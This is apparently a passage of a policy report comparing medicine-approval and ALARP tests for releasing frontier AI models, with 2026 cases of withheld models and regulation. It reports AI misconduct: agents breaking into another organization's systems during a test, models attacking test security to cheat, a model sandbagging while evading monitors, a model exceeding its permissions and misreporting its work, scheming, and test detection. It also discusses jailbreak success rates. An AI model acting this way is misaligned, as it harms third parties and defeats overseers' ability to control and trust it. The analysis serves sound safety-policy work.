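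The line between duty and policy was less clear at major chemical sites. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance for inspectors, a company had to reduce any risk in the unacceptable region "almost irrespective of cost". The guidance did not cover what should happen if nothing worked. But where a risk was unacceptable only because so many people might die at once, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions, and it looked to companies to take reasonably cheap measures voluntarily.

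### Changes to the test

HSE is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors, which contain the "essence or ethos" passage, and is moving the three-region framework to new web pages. In June 2025 HSE said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

The gross disproportion test faces a stronger challenge in the nuclear industry. In November 2025 a government taskforce recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), an article published by the law firm Burges Salmon, acknowledges that the firm had proposed almost the same wording. The article quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. If "proportionate" meant that costs should not exceed benefits, the most the company in the example would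 have to spend on safety would fall from £4 million to £400,000.

The UK government chose a smaller change. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and hoped to finish by the end of the year. It also asked an expert panel to clarify what counts as a tolerable risk in that industry, without revising HSE's framework. By late September, some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, according to Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that the government expects to complete the whole programme by the end of 2027.

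Another reform would bring nuclear regulation a little closer to the regulation of medicines. The government says ONR cannot currently consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power in its decisions, and plans to let it consider national security, the climate and economic growth.

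## On what tests have frontier AI models been held back so far?

In 2026, AI companies and the US government held back at least five frontier models, some for a few weeks and some permanently. The companies cited safeguards and the models' behaviour, while the government cited security and published no test for its decisions.

| Model | Who held it back | From | Public release | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
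| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | None, but the related Fable 5 came out on 9 June | Whether safeguards could contain its hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, after a US government order | 12 June | Returned after some weeks | None published |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Late June | 9 July | None published |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By August | 3 September | Whether safeguards were sufficient for a "Critical" hacking ability |
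| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | 28 September | None, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Whether it kept to its permissions and reported its actions accurately |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April because of its hacking ability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company also published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and safety tests, the first it had published for a model without a commercial release.

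Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start in fixing them.

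A bank's security team and a gang that wants to rob it can use the same skill, so the balance of good and harm depends on who has the model. Anthropic could keep much of the benefit and avoid much of the risk by choosing who uses it.

Anthropic made a wider release conditional on safeguards. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models, quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped users could eventually deploy models of its class safely. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use. The company had previously considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information. A small group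 of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had waited for better safeguards rather than a less capable model, and the wait gave the defenders about two months to repair their software.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published a more exact test in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

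OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at this level. The model got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether it can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 flaws that became known more recently. While working on it, Astra discovered two new flaws and used them in an attack. In an expert-led test, it also produced an attack that began when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

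OpenAI may still release a model rated Critical, but the rating obliges it to have stronger safeguards, both against criminals who use the model and against the model acting without permission. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking one of its hacking tests had recently acted without permission by breaking into another organization's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

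OpenAI then tested the safeguards by asking for forbidden help with hacking, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added other layers, such as automatic filters and stricter limits for high-risk accounts.

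To test for unauthorized action, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. By the rule of three, Astra's zero does not rule out a low true rate. OpenAI also deployed monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". At first only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Some safety results had got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform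 in tests without being caught.

OpenAI's test combines a capability threshold with a safeguard threshold. The test leaves out the model's benefits, but they influenced who got early access, because OpenAI wanted defenders to have the hacking abilities. Unlike a company under the ALARP duty, OpenAI could stop adding safeguards once it considered the risk low enough, even if further ones required little sacrifice. It did accept some sacrifice, because the monitors use a lot of computing power and sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

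### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about the work it had done (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026, a Reuters report). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within scope and authorisation and one on how it told users about its work.

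A model asked to delete old files from one folder fails in both ways if it also clears a second folder and then reports that it touched only the first. A model with little hacking skill can fail like this, so this bar applies to how the model behaves, while the Critical level depends on what it can do.

Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy. In a benefit-risk assessment, a large enough improvement could have outweighed the failures. Jain's statement doesn't show whether OpenAI treated its bar as a minimum that no benefit could offset or thought the improvement too small, and it gives no figure for the bar.

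Users lost relatively little from the decision, only the difference between the two versions, because they already had GPT-6 Astra. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that, by OpenAI's account, the new model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

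A model withheld from the public can still do damage while the company tests or uses it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did their damage during a test. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe in development too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. For GPT-6 Astra, the company also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended and can block it from internal use.

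### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter was sent. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

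CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

Officials cited national security. Anthropic understood their concern to be a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The blog post *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) reports that Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could do the same. The company warned that applying this standard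 to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases.

OpenAI's later results give that warning some support. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in the company's jailbreak tests. If one successful jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawal, OpenAI would also have had to withdraw Astra, unless the model's other safeguards blocked every request it failed to refuse.

Anthropic's point about other public models matters because removing Fable 5 prevented little harm if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check its account against the government's evidence. The Cato Institute complains that officials justified the order with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation.

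Export controls are also a strange tool for this purpose, because they restrict who may receive a technology. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, any American could have kept using the jailbreak.

The Cato Institute reports that Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get the controls on Fable 5 lifted. The model returned after some weeks with new guardrails that limited its abilities and more often passed requests to a weaker model. This was similar to a restriction on a medicine, since users got back a safer but less useful product.

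### GPT-5.6

The government acted earlier in the case of GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy, had cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

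OpenAI agreed and gave access to around 20 approved organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It may have had little freedom to refuse. The Commerce Department had already acted against Fable 5 after that model's release, and, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval. Altman wrote in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long-term model".

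The restriction lasted about two weeks. After technical testing and talks with its executives, OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). OpenAI said at the time that companies and the government were working without final standards for releasing such models.

### The American review

Those standards were supposed to follow from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. Mingyan Liu explains the order's review process in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A small group of national security officials develops classified benchmarks of how well models can hack. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Those that do are "covered frontier models", a term the order doesn't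 publicly define.

Participation is voluntary. If a participating developer's model is covered, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing these partners either.

The classified benchmark is a capability threshold used to select models for early government access. It does not specify which safeguards would be good enough for release. The order is expressly not intended to create a licence, so it does not need to set a standard for release. But in practice officials had to decide when the public could have GPT-5.6, and they could not decide that from a measure of how dangerous the model is without a standard for its safeguards.

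Secrecy has a purpose, since publishing a hacking benchmark might give attackers ideas. But Liu objects that the NSA's director both writes the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that government-funded research centres, such as one run by MITRE, check the evaluation standards, because these centres do not depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. Officials would still make the final decision. She also wants the US standards institute, NIST, to publish criteria for trusted partners.

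The White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is another set of voluntary commitments. It gives officials no legal power to refuse a release.

### The complaint about unknown standards

The Cato Institute, a critic of this system, wrote of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would make them safe enough. It considers the voluntary review to be, in effect, a licensing system, because a company that declines to take part may face export controls or other retaliation. The company would have no published reasons to challenge and no established route of appeal. Cato wants Congress to replace the system with a statute that limits what officials can do.

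The administration came closest to an answer in July, when an unnamed White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light" for GPT-5.6, saying no such permission was necessary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official addressed the charge of secret licensing but did not explain the standard. The denial is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported warning, or with the weeks in which customers needed the government's clearance to use the model.

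Cato overstates its case a little. Anthropic knew roughly what worried officials about Fable 5, and a classified benchmark is a standard even if the public cannot see it. The missing part is the level of safeguards that would satisfy the government. Cato dislikes approval systems in general, but Anthropic, which accepts that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, also asked for clearer rules. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's call for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

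### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes companies' own tests legally binding. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model. It must follow that framework and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

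The law does not forbid any level of risk. But a company that releases a model without the safeguards its own framework requires may break California law as well as its own policy. A developer with a stricter framework therefore takes on a stricter legal duty.

New York came closer to a general release test. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The word "unreasonable" would have allowed arguments about a model's benefits and the cost of making it safer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, which has no such ban.

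### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty by evaluating a model, requiring the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restricting the model's availability or having it withdrawn from the market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

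A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so these powers are more like the power to suspend or withdraw a medicine than the power to refuse one. Like workplace safety law, the Act requires developers to reduce risk, but it does not adopt the British test of gross disproportion.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A signatory must define in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, using measurable tiers based largely on what a model can do. It must then assess each model, allowing a margin for error, and may release the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.

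This risk acceptance step is a threshold that can stop a release, but each developer sets its own criteria. Two companies could therefore both follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models, unless the Commission found one company's criteria inadequate.

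## Would the two tests reach different decisions about the same AI model?

The choice of test would matter even if every developer had to apply the same one, because the medicine test and the ALARP duty can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

### Five differences between the tests

| Point | Medicine test | ALARP duty |
|---|---|---|
| Default if nobody proves anything | The product stays off the market | The activity continues |
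| Burden of proof | The company must show that the product works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | The duty-holder must show that each measure it leaves out is grossly disproportionate |
| Whose benefits count | Patients', and only benefits to health | Nobody's directly, but the duty-holder's own losses count as part of the sacrifice |
| When risk reduction may stop | When the benefits outweigh the remaining risk | When every further measure would be grossly disproportionate |
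| Risk that remains | The regulator accepts it because of the benefits, and can withdraw the product later | The duty-holder may run it, but must act if a new measure becomes practicable |

The default and the burden of proof matter most when there is little evidence. Suppose a developer cannot estimate how often its model would help someone attack a power grid. Under the medicine test, that uncertainty alone could be enough to withhold the model. Under ALARP, the developer could release it after adopting every safeguard except those it could show to be grossly disproportionate.

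The tests also treat the remaining risk differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Under ALARP, the developer would ask whether removing the last 1% would cost far too much, whereas a regulator using the medicine test would ask whether the model's benefits justify that 1%. If nobody knows how to reduce it further, ALARP requires nothing more of the developer, but the regulator can still refuse the model.

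### Three invented models

The table describes three models in a common unit, such as £1 million. Expected harm is the size of the harm to the public multiplied by its probability. The public benefit excludes the developer's profit.

| Model | Public benefit | Developer's profit | Expected harm | Further safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 120 | None available |
| B | 300 | 40 | 120 | None available |
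| C | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | Costs 15 and removes 10 of the harm |

A regulator using the medicine test would authorize B and C but refuse A, because A's harm exceeds its public benefit by 20. The developer's profit does not count. If it did, A's benefits would total 160 and the regulator would authorize it too. The regulator would not require C's safeguard, since C's benefits already outweigh its harm.

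If the developers have an ALARP duty and everyone takes the release of the models as given, A and B go ahead because there are no safeguards to add to them. C's developer must install the safeguard. It costs 1.5 times the harm it removes, but an illustrative disproportion factor of 3 requires the developer to pay up to three times that harm, or 30. On this reading, ALARP makes C a little safer but lets A go ahead, even though A does the public more harm than good.

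### If non-release counts as a safety measure

The results change if withholding a model counts as a safety measure like any other. With a factor of 3, A's developer would have to sacrifice up to 360 to avert a harm of 120. It would lose only 60 in profit by withholding A, so it must do so. B's developer would lose only 40 and must also withhold its model, although a medicine regulator would authorize B.

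C's developer may release its model. Once the developer has installed the safeguard, withholding C would cost it 485 in profit and avert the remaining harm of 40. The developer has to sacrifice at most 120 to avert that much harm.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine test | Withhold | Release | Release as it is |
| ALARP, with release taken as given | Release | Release | Release with the safeguard |
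| ALARP, with non-release as a measure and profit as the sacrifice | Withhold | Withhold | Release with the safeguard |
| ALARP, with non-release as a measure and public benefit as the sacrifice | Withhold | Withhold | Release with the safeguard |

ALARP can be the stricter test. B's developer would have to withhold the model even if the sacrifice included the full public benefit of 300 as well as the developer's own 40, because the total of 340 is still less than 360.

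The two tests have the same structure. Let S be the sacrifice involved in withholding the model, H the harm that withholding it averts, and k the disproportion factor. ALARP requires withholding the model unless S is greater than kH. If S is the public benefit, this is the medicine test when k is 1, and the medicine test with each unit of harm counted three times when k is 3.

Counting only the developer's loss gives strange results. A charity that gave away a model with a public benefit of 10,000 and an expected harm of 1 would have no profit to lose, so it would have to withhold the model. A company that expected a profit of 400 from a model with no public benefit and an expected harm of 120 could release it. HSE leaves customers' losses out of the sacrifice, which is reasonable for a machine guard that customers never notice but much less so for a measure that takes the whole product away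 from them.

On these figures, withholding B leaves the public worse off by 180, even if the public's loss counts. The extra weight on harm may still be justified, because the people harmed may not be those who benefit, and because a developer has an interest in underestimating the harm. If the true harm were more than 2.5 times the estimate, B would do more harm than good.

### Does UK law treat non-release as a measure?

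UK law does not settle whether non-release is a safety measure. Under HSE's guidance it probably isn't one, particularly where a business depends on the dangerous design. But a developer that already sells an older model would struggle to argue that its business depends on releasing the new one. Feakins and colleagues also describe eliminating the hazard as the first line of defence in safety engineering, with risk reduction next where elimination is impossible.

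The developer can also withhold a model from some people and not others. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that a model can be unacceptable for public release but potentially acceptable if only trusted users have access. Suppose that limiting B to vetted organizations would preserve 150 of its public benefit and 25 of its profit, and cut the harm from 120 to 5. The restriction would sacrifice a total of 165 to avert a harm of 115. This is within the limit of 345, so ALARP would require the restriction. Withholding B from the vetted organizations as well would sacrifice at least 25 to avert a harm of 5. This exceeds the limit of 15, so the developer could let them keep access.

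### How much harm does withholding avert?

Withholding a model may prevent less harm than its release would cause. If B's developer kept using the model internally, and that use caused 30 of the 120 units of harm, withholding B would prevent only 90. The limit on the sacrifice would then fall to 270. B could be released if the public benefit of 300 counted towards the sacrifice, but not if only the profit of 40 did.

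Rival models can make a bigger difference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that many developers assess a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Suppose a rival's model would cause 110 of B's 120 units of harm anyway. Withholding B then averts only 10 units, and the limit of 30 is less than the developer's profit of 40, so the developer could release B. The public would also lose less if B were withheld, because many users could switch to the rival's model.

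Every developer can use the same argument. If each new model adds 10 units of harm to the previous model's total, no single increase looks serious, but the total keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and point out that developers do not share a common baseline.

### What the AI literature says about ALARP

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recommended using ALARP for AI while the EU was still negotiating the Act, three years before the withheld models of 2026. The European Commission had proposed that providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected that a provider can always add one more safeguard, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

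They based the objection on experience with medical devices. In 2010 the Commission rejected a standard that treated "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP, and a later version left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then said they were unsure when a company could stop reducing risk. One consultancy advised companies that wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document, so a rule meant to be strict had encouraged companies to hide their reasoning.

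Fraser and Bello y Villarino's version of ALARP is broader than HSE's because it also weighs a product's lost usefulness against the reduction in risk. A speed limit of 5 km an hour would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly useless. Under current guidance on medical devices, a manufacturer need not reduce an electrosurgical tool's power so far that the tool no longer works.

Even after a manufacturer has reduced a medical device's risks as far as possible, European rules also require the overall balance of benefits and risks to be acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would apply the same principle to AI. If a regulator combined the medicine test with an ALARP duty that assumed the model would be released, it would refuse A, authorize B and require C's safeguard. This would avoid the weakest result of each test, since ALARP alone would allow A's release and the medicine test alone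 would not require C's worthwhile safeguard.

They also think ALARP suits AI because the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit can rise with the risk, which gives extra weight to unlikely but very grave harms. They acknowledge that applying the test would require difficult value judgements, and that commercial developers have an interest in lowering costs. They therefore want regulators to guide those judgements and the people affected to contribute to them.

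Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, some of whom work at HSE, apply the idea in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) to a narrow AI program that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare three options: a human inspector, whom they assume to be perfect; the program alone; and a hybrid, in which the inspector checks the weld whenever the program reports one of the two most serious defects. For a sound weld, the expected cost of inspection and unnecessary repairs is £350 with the inspector, £93 with the program and £44 with the hybrid. For a cracked weld, the inspector is cheapest, at £1,350 compared with £3,156 for the program alone and £3,441 for the hybrid, because a missed crack can lead to an expensive failure.

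If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is the best choice when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. This calculation counts the program's benefits and includes the option of not using it, so people who work with ALARP sometimes treat non-use as an alternative. However, Di Francesco and colleagues consider the risk low enough once further testing costs more than it is worth, which is an ordinary cost-benefit test and less demanding than gross disproportion.

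Costs are easier to estimate for weld inspection than for a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues list ALARP among the established criteria for accepting risk, but they consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty. It handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. The same problem affects the medicine test and any numerical test of gross disproportion.

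A single figure for harm can also hide important differences. B's 120 might all come from small frauds, or 110 might come from fraud and 10 from a slight chance of a biological attack. Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed method for combining such risks, and ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### A fixed limit for catastrophes

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a catastrophe such as human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it makes the expected harm infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because the person responsible could still deploy the model when further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

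If a catastrophe counts as an infinite harm, no finite sacrifice to reduce its probability is disproportionate. Under ALARP, the developer would have to adopt every safeguard that made the catastrophe even slightly less likely, and withhold the model if withholding counted as a safeguard. ALARP would allow a release only if somebody gave the catastrophe a finite value, or if withholding did not count and the developer had already adopted every available safeguard.

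Another problem with a finite value is that a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. Suppose C's expected harm of 50 comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 500,000. The medicine test and ALARP still allow C's release, just as they would if the 50 came from many petty frauds. The safeguard only reduces the chance to 1 in 12,500. If developers released 100 models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%.

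People can recover from petty fraud and correct the mistake that allowed it, but they may not be able to do either after a catastrophe. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, contrast AI with ordinary projects, whose harms have limits people can estimate reasonably well. A bridge collapse, for example, will not kill a billion people. Experts disagree widely about how likely frontier AI is to cause disasters, and predictions of how a model will behave are guesses.

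This is a good reason to add a fixed limit to either test. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of catastrophe would keep C off the market until its developer had reduced the chance by a further factor of eight, however large the benefits. HSE's framework already combines such limits with a duty to reduce risks that fall below them. The American aviation regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing, which should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

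An early draft of the EU's code for AI developers had a similar structure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a passage under which developers would specify when they would not proceed. They would have to stop if they could not keep a risk below an unacceptable level, or if they had not done enough to reduce a risk that was already below that level.

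At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes such thresholds as one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release. But most of these thresholds are vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help for someone making a biological weapon) because they include no number that a regulator could enforce consistently.

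### Putting a number on the limit

Anterola and colleagues show what a numerical limit might involve. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic risks. The comparison is rough because the law applies the figure to a single incident, while they apply it to a year's harm.

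On their central assumptions, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would cause less than $1 billion of extra harm a year only if the developer cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. This implies that public access would cause about $67 billion of extra harm a year. They describe their inputs as illustrative and say that nobody has shown that existing access controls reduce exposure that much.

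Following Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), they use estimates of harm to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. They don't propose the limit as a release rule, and a company would still need to assess its own model and safeguards before releasing it. This approach reduces the influence of any one doubtful estimate, but it also means crossing the threshold does not by itself keep a model off the market.

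A numerical limit can also be too generous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1% a month as judged by outside assessors. One company at that cap would create a risk of about 11% a year, and five would together create about 45% if their risks were independent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, even one company's 11% would be more than 1,000 times HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public.

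The cap is strict only compared with the danger the group fears. In its example, developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. One company at the cap would create a risk of about 16% over the same period.

A limit can also conflict with other goals. Gan models a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Bringing it under the ceiling would take at least 17 months even if the developer devoted all its computing power to that research, and longer if the research went badly. If the research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

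One policy that Gan considers starts with a period of pure safety research. If research were only just productive enough for that policy to keep both promises, the policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. Gan deliberately does not convert the lost services and the risk into a common unit. A regulator with a fixed limit would not have to make that conversion for each model, but it would still have to decide how much benefit to give up when it chose the limit.

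## How far does medicine approval fit frontier AI models?

A limit on the chance of catastrophe, or a comparison of benefits and harm, is useful only if somebody can identify the model, measure its risk and stop a developer who ignores the result. Regulators can usually do the equivalent for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this possible and examine how well frontier AI meets them. They find that it meets them poorly for now, but stress that new policies or changes in the industry could improve the fit.

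### An identifiable product

A drug's approval applies to a particular molecule. Patients get the same substance that the company tested, so regulators can combine the experience of thousands of patients to learn about its risks.

An AI model may change after its tests. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), which may weaken its safeguards. A customer can also connect the unchanged model to a bank account or a company's servers, where its mistakes do more damage. The regulator must decide which of these changes create a new product. If all of them do, it will get more applications than it can handle, but if none does, people may end up using something quite unlike the model it approved. Reports of faults also become harder to combine, because a fault in one version may not exist in another.

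Medicine regulators also handle companies' applications to change medicines that are already on the market. An AI regulator could require a new application only for changes that add a dangerous ability.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, would require approval for any model whose developer plans to train it with more than a set amount of computing power. This rule is simple, and a regulator can check it before training starts. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, and the proposal lists the risk of covering safe models among its five main challenges. A threshold based on training also misses abilities that developers add cheaply afterwards. Lawfare makes a similar criticism of state and federal bills, whose definitions of AI may not fit future models.

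The AI Now Institute, a research organization, concluded in 2024 that the FDA's approach fits applications of AI better than the base models they are built on. Unlike a base model, a program that looks for fractures in X-rays has a defined use and errors that are easy to count. However, requiring approval for applications would do little about a criminal who uses the base model directly without seeking approval.

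### Known developers

Every drug application has a sponsor, the company that submits it and is accountable for its contents. The industry is also small enough for regulators to know who is testing what.

Frontier AI looks similar in one respect, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. *Certified Safe* counts this as a point in favour of approval. Carpenter and Ezell agree that high costs may keep the number of developers manageable, but more efficient training or cheap ways of improving somebody else's model could let smaller organizations in.

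The company that deploys a model is also often not the one that developed it. A bank that builds a customer service agent decides what the agent may do and how closely to monitor it, but knows much less about the model than the developer does. *Safe Before Sale*, a 2023 paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA to propose approval gates for the base models. Carpenter and Ezell cite it for the idea that regulators might approve what deployers do as well as what developers do. In medicine, licensed doctors and pharmacists control how patients get a drug after its approval, but there is no comparable profession between companies that deploy AI and the public.

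### Tests that measure the risk

Regulators know most of what can go wrong with a drug. Doctors have standard ways to measure liver damage, for example, and know how it progresses and affects patients. Many side effects are common enough in trials for statisticians to estimate their rates.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that this is perhaps where AI fits the medicine model worst, because there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers rely heavily on red teaming, in which people try to make a model cause harm. Red teaming, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks, tends to find the weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. The stress tests that American authorities ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

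An AI model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which a medicine cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models may detect tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the same problem in fixed tests. OpenAI also monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

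### What outside reviewers found in 2026

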